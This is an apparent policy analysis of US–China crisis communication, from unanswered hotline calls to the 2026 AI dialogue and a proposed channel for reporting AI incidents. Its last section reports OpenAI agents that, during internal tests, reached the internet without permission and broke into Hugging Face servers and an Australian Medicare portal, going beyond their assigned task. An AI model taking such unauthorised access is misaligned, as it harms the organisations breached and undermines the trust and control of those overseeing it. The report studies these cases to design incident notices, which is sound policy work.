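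The calls that Chinese officials are known to have ignored came from the US embassy in Beijing, where one diplomat described "the day of phone calls not returned". Morris and Marcrum write that the silence lasted 24 hours. Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Either way, Beijing was slow to respond through ordinary channels, but this provides little evidence about hotlines.

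In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Freeman and McFarland report this but don't say which line the two men tried.

Some news reports, such as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, say that Beijing suspended the hotline. According to Karson and Koh, China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant but never formally suspended it. China did cancel several sets of military talks, including the maritime ones, and these cancellations are easy to confuse with a suspension of the phone line. An American official who requested a call that month would probably have had no answer, but China did not announce that the line had closed.

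The best-documented refusal came in February 2023, after a large Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Washington considered it a spy craft, while China said it was gathering weather data. Within hours of an American fighter shooting it down on 4 February, Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, according to Pentagon officials cited in *'It just rang'* (Knickmeyer, 2023). The Chinese defence ministry confirmed the refusal and said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Wei therefore turned down a request he had received, rather than leaving a call unanswered.

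The title of Knickmeyer's article comes from an earlier incident, in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser at the Pentagon, recalled that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. This is the clearest description of a call ringing unanswered, although it rests on one person's memory.

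### Why Chinese officials did not take the calls

The equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, told Knickmeyer that Chinese staff answered American test calls and thanked the callers for holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything more sensitive, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but nothing happened.

According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders regard crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders". On this view, American forces may take more risks near China if they can quickly explain away an accident, just as drivers may go faster when they feel safe. Using the lines would therefore reward the behaviour Beijing wants to stop.

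The argument fits Hainan best, because the EP-3 was collecting intelligence off the Chinese coast. It also fits Pelosi's visit, which Beijing saw as an American provocation. The Belgrade bombing had nothing to do with patrols near China, although Chinese leaders may still have wanted to stop Clinton from talking his way out of the consequences. The balloon is the hardest case to explain this way, because a Chinese craft had entered US airspace.

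Silence may also deter the United States, because American commanders may hold back if they don't know how China will react. Morris, a former Pentagon official, and Marcrum, a US Army colonel, find some support for this in a 2020 textbook of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It tells officers to share some information in a crisis but to manage "the relationship between concealed intentions and communicating information". The textbook also recommends military coercion and, if that fails, a small battle to prevent a larger one.

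Pelosi's visit to Taiwan is the strongest example of uncertainty as a deterrent. China held large exercises around the island afterwards, and American planners had to guess how far the exercises would go. Uncertainty could deter much less in the other cases. China had no military response to the Belgrade bombing to hide, and the Americans had already shot down the balloon by the time Austin called about it.

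A simpler explanation is that Chinese officers have no authority to answer. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders travel down more easily than information travels up, and a junior official who talks to foreigners risks accusations of foreign influence. Morris and Marcrum add that senior PLA officers can speak to a foreign military in a crisis only after civilian leaders have approved what they will say, which can take days.

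Such a system should produce a delay and then an answer, as happened in 2001 and 2009. It explains Belgrade less well, because Jiang was himself the top leader, though he may have wanted his colleagues' agreement first. Chinese leaders also had time to approve a response to Pelosi's trip, since they knew about it in advance. When Wei refused to discuss the balloon, the ministry gave a political reason and did not ask for more time.

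China refused some contacts to signal displeasure. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the region, told senators in 2023 that China closed and reopened channels to show displeasure or pleasure. China publicly suspended military exchanges after the Belgrade embassy bombing and cancelled talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Its 2023 remark about the "proper atmosphere" was also a public rebuke. The Hainan case fits this explanation poorly, because the foreign ministry answered within a day and then negotiated over the crew.

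The two most convincing explanations therefore apply to different cases. China's response to the Hainan incident seems to reflect slow decision-making, while its responses to Pelosi's visit and the balloon seem to have been deliberate signals. A better phone line could help only in cases like Hainan. Freeman and McFarland pass on a suggestion from Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. He proposes a text line that would let each country acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior officer could then confirm that a message had arrived without committing the government to anything. But if Beijing wants Washington to notice its silence, it could withhold the acknowledgement too.

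The Chinese military did take an important call in the autumn of 2020. American officials had learned that it feared a surprise US attack before the election, and Milley used the defence link to reassure his counterpart. He reportedly said, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time" (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

Milley's words alone proved little, since an American general planning an attack might have said the same. But his counterpart badly wanted to know what the Americans intended, and he could listen without saying anything about Chinese plans. Freeman and McFarland partly credit retired officers and scholars who took part in unofficial talks and had told the Pentagon how worried Beijing was.

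### Who gains from an open line

The US regularly sends ships and aircraft to watch Chinese forces from just outside Chinese territory, while China has no comparable patrols off California. In June 2026, after a round of maritime talks, the Chinese military said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China" (Anadolu, *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'*, 2026). Transparency helps the watching side learn more and lowers its risk of a clash, but the watched side gains from opacity because the watcher must then allow for reactions it can't predict.

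A safety line could leave China worse off. Suppose, as an invented example, that each surveillance flight is worth 5 points to Washington and has a 1% chance of ending in a collision.

| | No working line | Working line |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a collision to Washington | 600 | 300 |
| Expected cost per flight | 6 | 3 |
| Net value of a flight | −1 | +2 |
| Does Washington fly? | No | Yes |

The phone line halves the damage from a collision, so the flight becomes worth making. China then loses some secrets on every flight and faces a risk of collision it would have avoided without the line.

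The United States has continued reconnaissance flights near China for decades without a dependable phone line. It did not stop after the Hainan collision, and China was still complaining about the flights in 2026. There is little sign that leaving the phones unanswered has deterred them, and it has increased the risk that an accident escalates. Chinese leaders may still believe that not answering deters the flights, or they may refuse on principle to make them safer.

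Hu Bo of Peking University argues more broadly, in Freeman and McFarland's summary, that the United States and the Soviet Union could be open with each other because they were roughly balanced, but that China cannot be as open because it is weaker than the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University adds that Beijing prioritizes building up and concealing its ability to retaliate over reassuring its rivals.

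These interests can change from one crisis to the next. In 2020 China feared an attack and wanted information. In 2023 China was accused of spying, but it still refused to talk, probably because Austin would have asked about the balloon's mission. Beijing may find a safety line more useful as Chinese ships and aircraft operate farther from home.

That could explain why China pushed for the 2026 memorandum, but Beijing has often negotiated new channels after a crisis to repair relations. Agreeing to a channel did not mean that it would answer the next call. It began the talks that led to the presidential line after the 1996 Taiwan Strait confrontation, and it agreed to the defence link after a tense year in which it had destroyed a satellite in a missile test and turned US warships away from Hong Kong before a storm.

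### The maritime talks

The two militaries have had a steadier record with the meetings held under their 1998 maritime agreement. The Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* calls for an annual meeting, with an admiral or general leading each delegation, and for working groups of specialists. The suggested topics are narrow, such as search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, and how to interpret the international rules for avoiding collisions. The two sides keep the details private and publish only a summary that both have approved.

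These arrangements avoid several of the problems with phone calls. The two sides settle the agenda beforehand, so Chinese officers can arrive with positions their leaders have already approved. Nobody has to explain a crisis while it is happening. The subject is also fairly safe to discuss, since an officer can describe how a destroyer should signal to another ship without revealing what its sonar can detect. US Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American military operations in the region, says the talks are meant only to manage risk, not to resolve disagreements.

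The meetings have survived crises, but with interruptions. In April 2002, a year after the Hainan collision, the delegations met and the Americans toured a Chinese naval ship. The Office of International Information Programs (2002) called the atmosphere professional and cooperative, but this was only the third annual meeting in more than four years. China stopped the meetings after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two sides have met twice a year since. The narrow, technical agenda did not protect the talks from politics, though it may have made them easier to restart.

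The second round of talks in 2026 took place in Shanghai on 18–20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. The American delegation included people from the Pacific Fleet, the Air Force and the Coast Guard, and the US command described the sessions as talks between operators. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), the two sides reviewed how well their forces had followed the 2014 rules for encounters and discussed topics for 2027. The Chinese statement didn't describe any specific encounters or give figures, so outsiders can't tell whether dangerous incidents have become less common.

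*US Return to Asia* (2012), a Chinese commentary published in translation by Watching America, complained of "13 Years of Stagnation" because the agreement had still not become a mature mechanism. The meetings have become more regular since 2024, but relations were also improving in 2026, and both governments presented military contacts as a result of their leaders' summits. It is not yet known whether the renewed talks would continue through another crisis over Taiwan.

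Regular contact keeps a channel in working order, which is why Karson and Koh want any AI incident channel to carry routine exchanges. But the maritime talks deal with accidents between ships and aircraft. Experts cited by Kommersant consider such mechanisms inadequate for a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan, where officers would need to know what the other government planned to do next.

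## The US–China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

The US–China AI talks have lacked the routine of the two countries' maritime talks, where officers know in advance what they will discuss. Between 2024 and 2026 the two governments changed the officials in charge of the AI talks, the talks' name and their place in the wider relationship.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI risks when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts and wanted to compare how each country assessed the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese team, led by diplomats, wanted to discuss US export controls on advanced chips. Before the meeting, American officials had ruled out discussing those controls or doing any joint research on frontier models.

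The two sides issued no joint statement. In its own summary, the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Outsiders could learn each government's complaints from these summaries, but not how either country tested its AI models.

China's choice of delegates limited what it could have disclosed. If an American engineer had asked how Chinese laboratories check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a diplomat who didn't know could not have revealed anything sensitive or given a useful answer. Beijing may have chosen diplomats to prevent such disclosures, or because it treated AI as a matter for its foreign ministry, like most disputes with Washington.

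In August 2024 the two governments said they would hold a second round at a suitable time, but they did not hold one under Biden. In November the leaders met in Lima and made their pledge on nuclear weapons. The Geneva meeting may have helped officials prepare the pledge, though they had other channels for that.

### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration took up the subject in the spring of 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Such a model makes dangerous misunderstandings more likely. If a criminal group used one to shut down a Chinese port, Beijing might suspect the US government, which could be just as surprised. Washington would then want a quick way to tell Beijing it was not responsible.

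The US government knew more about Mythos than the Chinese government did because an American company had built it. US officials could ask the developers for details that Chinese officials had to work out from published material or obtain by spying. Talks about Mythos could therefore reveal more to China than to the United States.

Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to talk, and Xinhua called the planned meetings an "intergovernmental dialogue". China had used the same name for the Geneva talks, which suggested that it meant to continue them. But the first session took four months to arrange, and by then both governments had assigned the subject to their trade negotiators.

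### New York, September 2026

He Lifeng and Bessent met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the talks had been successful and had focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Bessent also said that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026). Xinhua described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive in a report carried by China Daily (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

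China's commerce ministry disclosed more about trade than about AI. Its spokesman, He Yadong, told reporters on 24 September that the two sides had discussed tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, and had reached several points of consensus. On AI, he said only that they had held their "first dialogue" under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This was accurate, because the Geneva meeting had not been part of the trade consultations. Calling the dialogue the first also spared both governments from explaining what had happened to the earlier talks.

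The new arrangement has practical advantages. He Lifeng, a vice premier, is far senior to the officials who went to Geneva. He Lifeng and Bessent also deal with each other regularly, so they can raise AI without waiting for a summit.

The drawback is that He Lifeng and Bessent must now divide their attention between AI, tariffs and minerals, and a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could delay the AI talks. Export controls are also harder to keep off the agenda. In Geneva, American officials could say the talks were about safety and chips were a separate matter, but the trade consultations are mainly about trade restrictions. Neither man runs armed forces or an AI laboratory, so both depend on others for advice on military and technical questions.

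Before the summit, Bessent argued for more transparency, but the two countries are secretive about different things. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American engineers can download and test them. The leading American companies keep most of their weights secret but publish long reports on their safety tests. Neither government reveals much about how its armed forces use AI, which is what the other most needs to know in a crisis, and greater openness about commercial models would do little to change that.

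### The two texts of 25–26 September

After the Washington summit, each government published an account of what the leaders had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews's *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) gives the White House's main points. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, gives the Chinese version.

| Point | White House | China |
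|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of advanced AI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | A high-level exchange by November | The next dialogue, in November |

The two sides differ most in what they call the talks. According to Reuters, Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence", a polite response that committed it to nothing. Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, and no government wants to suggest it agreed to discuss only that. China's plainer name covers every kind of AI, including the industrial uses Beijing wants to promote. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway"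 for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The word "advanced" in the White House's version could narrow the subject of the talks. If a cheap, outdated program sent a drone across a border, the accident would fit the Chinese description better than the American one. "AI-related incidents" also sounds slightly broader than "AI incidents", since it could include a cyberattack by people who used AI as a tool. But this difference may come from translation, and neither government has drawn attention to it.

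The difference over the next meeting could matter more. Trump and Xi were already due to meet in November, and Washington could describe any discussion of AI there as a high-level exchange. It would be harder to call a meeting between presidents the next round of a dialogue that He Lifeng and Bessent lead.

The two accounts agree closely on most points, more so than the governments' accounts did after Geneva. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes a Reuters summary with the same basic elements: a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November and a channel for incidents. The Chinese account also included the general principle of human control.

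Both governments left out the details that officials would need to operate the channel:

- Triggers: neither said how serious an incident must be, or whether it has to affect the other country.
- Offices: neither named the office that would send and receive messages.
- Companies: neither said what AI developers would have to tell their own government, or how soon.

The office that receives a warning could determine how soon anyone can act on it. If China reported a runaway AI agent to the US Treasury, officials there would still have to find the people who defend American networks. A centre staffed day and night, like those that handle missile-launch notices, would lose less time.

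The gaps seem partly due to haste. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that a person involved on the Chinese side had said time was very short in September. The two countries therefore planned to take up specific problems in November. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account's article on 华尔街见闻, lists three. The governments could first agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Finally, they could place AI in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

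The last item goes beyond a bilateral channel and matches China's long-standing preference for broader forums. The other two show that the September agreement had settled little. If officials still had to define a major risk, they had not yet agreed when to use the channel.

### November 2026: a speech, new restrictions and a missing round

China protested about recent American trade restrictions when He Lifeng spoke by video with Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on 6 November. Xinhua's short account of the call does not mention AI. They may have discussed it without disclosing it, but trade was clearly more urgent for Beijing.

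Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue four days later, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and ways of keeping humans in command of AI. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

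According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, Bessent said the direct channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. The words "promptly" and "serious" went slightly further than the September accounts, since they imply speed and exclude minor faults. But he didn't set a deadline or define a serious incident, and he described the channel as one the two countries were still establishing.

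On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The measures aim to stop Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips from renting time on them in other countries. Bessent told CNBC after the summit that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, remained the best that Chinese customers could buy with a licence. According to The Straits Times, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

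Three days after the new restrictions, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the AI dialogue, but neither his account of it nor China's explained how the incident channel would work.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. It said that both sides had formally confirmed the date and that their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants in person and online, but it cited no official or document for this. It also said Bessent had confirmed on 10 November that preparations for a new round were under way, which goes further than the remarks that The Straits Times and Sputnik quote.

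No reliable public report confirms that the round took place, and no result from it is known. Both governments had said in September that they would meet in November, and on 24 November Abiri's article still gave that as the plan. After the New York session, Bessent spoke to reporters the same day and Xinhua published its account by the next, so silence after 27 November would be surprising if the two men had met again. Lower-ranking officials may have met in private, or the governments may have postponed the session.

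A postponement would fit the state of relations that week, when He Lifeng and Bessent had many trade issues to negotiate before they reached AI. On 25 November, the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20% tariff on China. China asked it to return to settling disputes through dialogue and said it reserved the right to respond. The trade truce between the two countries was due to end on 10 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China had extended its suspension of a ban on exports of several critical minerals for only two months, to 27 January.

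On 1 December, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to hold back Chinese AI through its rules on chips and rented computing power. It also objected to US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which it said had no factual basis (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). The Treasury also leads the AI talks for Washington. The talks can still be useful, since rivals often negotiate while imposing sanctions on each other, but a Chinese official could reasonably worry that anything he told Bessent's team about a company might be used to justify sanctions.

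Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن* (2026). As of early December, public evidence showed that the two countries had agreed to create an incident channel, but not that it was ready or that either had used it.

### The dispute over whether to talk

Some former US officials value the talks partly for what Washington can learn about Chinese advances. A delegation can find out which ministry has authority over AI, which accidents worry Chinese officials and how well those officials understand their own country's laboratories. Published research shows only a little of this. But the benefit depends on who attends. An American team would have learned much less about technology from the diplomats in Geneva than from engineers who had tested a model.

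Critics in Washington worry about what China could learn from the talks. An American expert who explains why a safety test is difficult may reveal what the best American models can do. Officials can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand what their experts may discuss.

The critics also fear that Washington will trade chips for promises about safety. This would be a poor exchange for the United States, because China could break a promise about software without anyone noticing, while the United States could not recall chips already running in Chinese data centres. The fear is more plausible because the same two men handle both AI and trade.

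There is little evidence of such a bargain so far. Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip to China in December 2025, before the new talks began, and his administration tightened the limits in November 2026, just before a summit. The Commerce Department controls chip exports, so Bessent, who runs the Treasury, would have trouble promising chips on his own authority. He has also acknowledged differences between the two departments' views, though he later played them down. But a president can overrule both departments, and Trump has treated export controls as negotiable before.

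Chinese scholars who support the talks want them to be reciprocal and limited in scope. They do not want China to answer American questions about its laboratories while Washington refuses to discuss its restrictions. Reciprocity is hard to measure because the same disclosure can hurt one country more than the other. If each country revealed how many advanced chips it had, the one with fewer might expose a shortage that its rival could make worse.

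Bessent told CNBC that Chinese chip-makers were "probably many years behind". China might prefer to say nothing in response, because confirming his estimate would expose a weakness if he is right, and correcting it could lead Washington to tighten its controls if he is wrong.

Others think exchanging views is too modest an aim. Abiri argues that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the talks from warnings after an accident to duties that might prevent one. Each government could impose these duties on its own companies without showing the other any models. But each would have to trust the other to enforce its rules, and companies under the stricter government would complain that it was letting their rivals take the market.

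Yuyuan Tantian argues that verbal commitments are not enough and wants consequences for a government that fails to report an incident. A penalty would give governments a stronger reason to report, but it could work only if the other side found out about the unreported incident. It might also make governments reluctant to accept a broad definition of an incident, since they could then be penalized for failing to report more kinds of events.

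In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. If negotiators insisted on binding limits from the start, they would probably get no agreement. For now, the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices is a better precedent, because it was useful even though it limited no weapons.

One proposal is to begin below the national level. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could first build trust and a framework for others to adopt. California is a plausible place to start because many of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters there, and it already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. It has also signed climate agreements with Chinese authorities. But it has no armed forces or foreign intelligence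 service of its own, so it couldn't assure Beijing that an attack by an AI agent was not a secret federal operation.

### Why intelligence gathering makes both sides say less

Each delegation reports to its government, which can use the information for any purpose. A Chinese official who describes a failed safety test to reassure the Americans can't stop them from passing the description to people who attack Chinese networks. American officials face the same risk when they share such information with China.

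In an invented example, a government is deciding whether to tell a rival about three subjects. It gains if the rival understands its position and loses if the rival exploits the information, so it should speak only if the gain is larger than the loss multiplied by the chance of exploitation.

| Subject | Gain | Loss if exploited | 10% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it tests whether a model refuses to help bomb-makers | 5 | 2 | Tell | Tell | Tell |
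| Which safety tests its models have failed | 6 | 10 | Tell | Tell | Withhold |
| How well its best model breaks into networks | 7 | 30 | Tell | Withhold | Withhold |

The information is the same in each column. The government says less only because it thinks the rival is more likely to exploit what it hears. It withholds the most revealing subject first, so an intelligence service that uses the talks to gather intelligence will tend to lose the answers it wants most.

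If China stops discussing failed tests, American officials gain less by discussing theirs, since they would get nothing in return. They may also ask fewer questions, because a question can reveal as much as an answer. An American who asks whether a Chinese model has ever copied itself to an outside server suggests that an American model might have done so.

Former officials who praise the talks as a way to learn about Chinese progress in AI may make the talks less informative. Their argument helps persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too. It gives Beijing a good reason to send people who know little, as it may have done in Geneva, or to limit those who know more to prepared statements.

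Neither government can credibly promise to ignore what it learns, since the other would have no way to check. Negotiators can instead choose subjects on which a rival could do little harm with what it learns. A narrow agenda, like that of the maritime talks, also makes it safer to send people who understand the technology. Incident reports are harder to handle this way, because nobody can know before an accident which secrets an honest account of it would expose.

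## What a notice of an AI incident would reveal

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 suggest what an honest account of an AI accident can expose. In both, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computer systems during internal tests. The warnings that followed did not pass between rival governments, but their recipients had questions that a rival would also ask, such as whether the intrusion was deliberate and whether it was over.

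### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world, many of them Chinese. Between 10 and 13 July, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into its servers while looking for help with the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July.

OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and they linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

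Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several early signs of trouble. In late May, one team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, but the leaders in charge didn't grasp how significant the earlier behaviour was. The cybersecurity tests resumed within days.

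OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and corrected its account over the next five weeks. OpenAI (2026) at first said that the agents ran on several models, including "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it explained that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also named Hugging Face as the only outside victim in the first announcement, then added four accounts on four other services on 28 July and an application on another company's cloud platform in August. A government that acted on the first version would have had an incomplete list of victims.

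### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's security team reviewed past tests and had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. The company waited another 29 days before telling Australia.

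In November an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence:

- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: The agency's security team finds the e-mail during a daily check of the inbox.
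- 15 September: The team confirms the flaw and rates the incident as low-impact. The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- 17 September: The responsible minister's senior advisers get a briefing.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident.

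Officials in Canberra first read the e-mail about the breach on 11 September, a day after they are often said to have learned of it, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The e-mail described a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff sensibly checked the flaw and repaired what they could. But a foreign company's AI agent had also broken into a government system, and a public tip-off inbox was a poor place to report that.

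Both sides also worried about publicity. On 18 September the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month. At the time, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with three other websites appeared "entirely normal". The later timeline shows the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites.

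On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports. This is good advice for governments too, but they have to decide which information to share.

### A draft notice

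Suppose the US government had decided on 21 July to tell the Chinese government about the Hugging Face intrusion. Chinese developers publish many models on the site, so the Chinese government might have suspected American intelligence agencies of tampering with them. The following notice is hypothetical, and its wording relies mainly on facts that OpenAI later published.

| Field | Draft wording | What the receiver needs it for | What it gives away | In the first message? |
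|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "10 to 13 July 2026." | Searching its own network records for those days | How long the sender took to notice | Yes |
| Systems affected | "Servers of Hugging Face, a US company. We are checking other services." | Finding out whether its companies are at risk | Where defences failed | Yes |
| Effect | "Unauthorised access, and copying of limited private data." | Deciding how strongly to respond | A rough idea of what the agents can do | Yes |
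| Intended? | "No. A company's AI agents went beyond their task in an internal test." | Deciding whether this is an attack | That the company lost control of its agents | Yes |
| Contained? | "Hugging Face has stopped the activity on its servers. The developer is halting the test." | Deciding whether to disconnect its own systems | Whether the sender is still in difficulty | Yes |
| Help requested | "Please tell our duty officer if you see related activity." | Knowing what to do and whom to contact | What the sender can't see for itself | Yes |
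| Model involved | "One released model and one research model." | Judging what similar agents might do | The existence of an unreleased model | No |
| Cause | "Software flaws and weak controls on the test." | Preventing a repeat, and repairing products it also uses | Unrepaired flaws and how the developer runs its tests | No, unless the receiver must make an urgent repair |
| How detected | "A security alert at the developer on 19 July." | Judging whether the sender would notice another case | What the sender's monitoring catches and misses | No |

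A Chinese official who received a notice and had to decide that evening whether to disconnect a company from Hugging Face would need to know the dates, which systems were affected and how far the incident had been contained. The model's name wouldn't change the decision. The first notice can therefore leave out the model, the cause and the detection method, which are also the most sensitive details.

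OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July was almost the reverse of this draft. It disclosed that OpenAI had a more capable unreleased model and had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, but it gave no dates for the intrusion. OpenAI was writing for defenders and said it wanted to help them understand what AI models could now do, which a government would not normally tell a rival. The correction about the "pre-release" model shows another risk of including optional details, because for a week a foreign intelligence service could reasonably have expected OpenAI to release that model soon.

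Some fields in a notice that look harmless can be sensitive for a different target. If the agents had broken into a well-protected military network, its name alone would have shown a rival how capable they were. The sender could give only the type of target, such as "a defence contractor". But if the system belonged to the rival, the sender would have to identify it so that the rival knew exactly where to look.

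The draft's main weakness is its answer of "No" to whether the intrusion was intended, since an attacker would give the same answer. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

The agents' record of their reasoning is probably the strongest evidence that the Hugging Face intrusion was an accident. OpenAI published excerpts in August that show the agents preoccupied with their test. But such records also reveal how the agents plan and which techniques they find useful. A government that shared them to prove its innocence would reveal some of the information that the short notice protects.

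Less revealing evidence can come from the victim. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so Beijing could have checked an American notice against an account Washington hadn't written. This would have confirmed that the intrusion had happened and stopped, but not why it had happened.

### What the proposed channels would carry

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, propose a channel for roughly this kind of notice. It would carry technical facts about incidents, and the two governments would discuss blame and intelligence elsewhere. Participation would be voluntary, and civilian agencies would run the channel because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen.

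Under the provisional proposal, the State Department would lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests models for the main US developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, its main AI regulator. This would put someone who understands the technology at each end. Three tiers would determine when and how the governments used the channel, but the proposal doesn't define them.

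Elmgren and Koh count an event as an incident if it endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". The Hugging Face intrusion might have qualified, but the Medicare breach almost certainly would not. This high threshold keeps trivial faults out of the channel, but a rival may be most suspicious of an intrusion that does no damage, because spies also try to read files without breaking anything. If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese ministry's network and copied a few documents, Beijing would want an explanation even though nobody needed an emergency response.

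*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, an IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, is modelled on the maritime talks. It would add regular meetings where officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials and company representatives would take part, with subgroups for military and civilian matters. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

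A review allows the first message to be short, because the sender can promise to explain the rest later. But the review would probably focus on the cause and the means of detection, so the sender would still have to decide a few weeks later whether to reveal secrets. By then it would have had time to repair the flaws and decide what its experts could say, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

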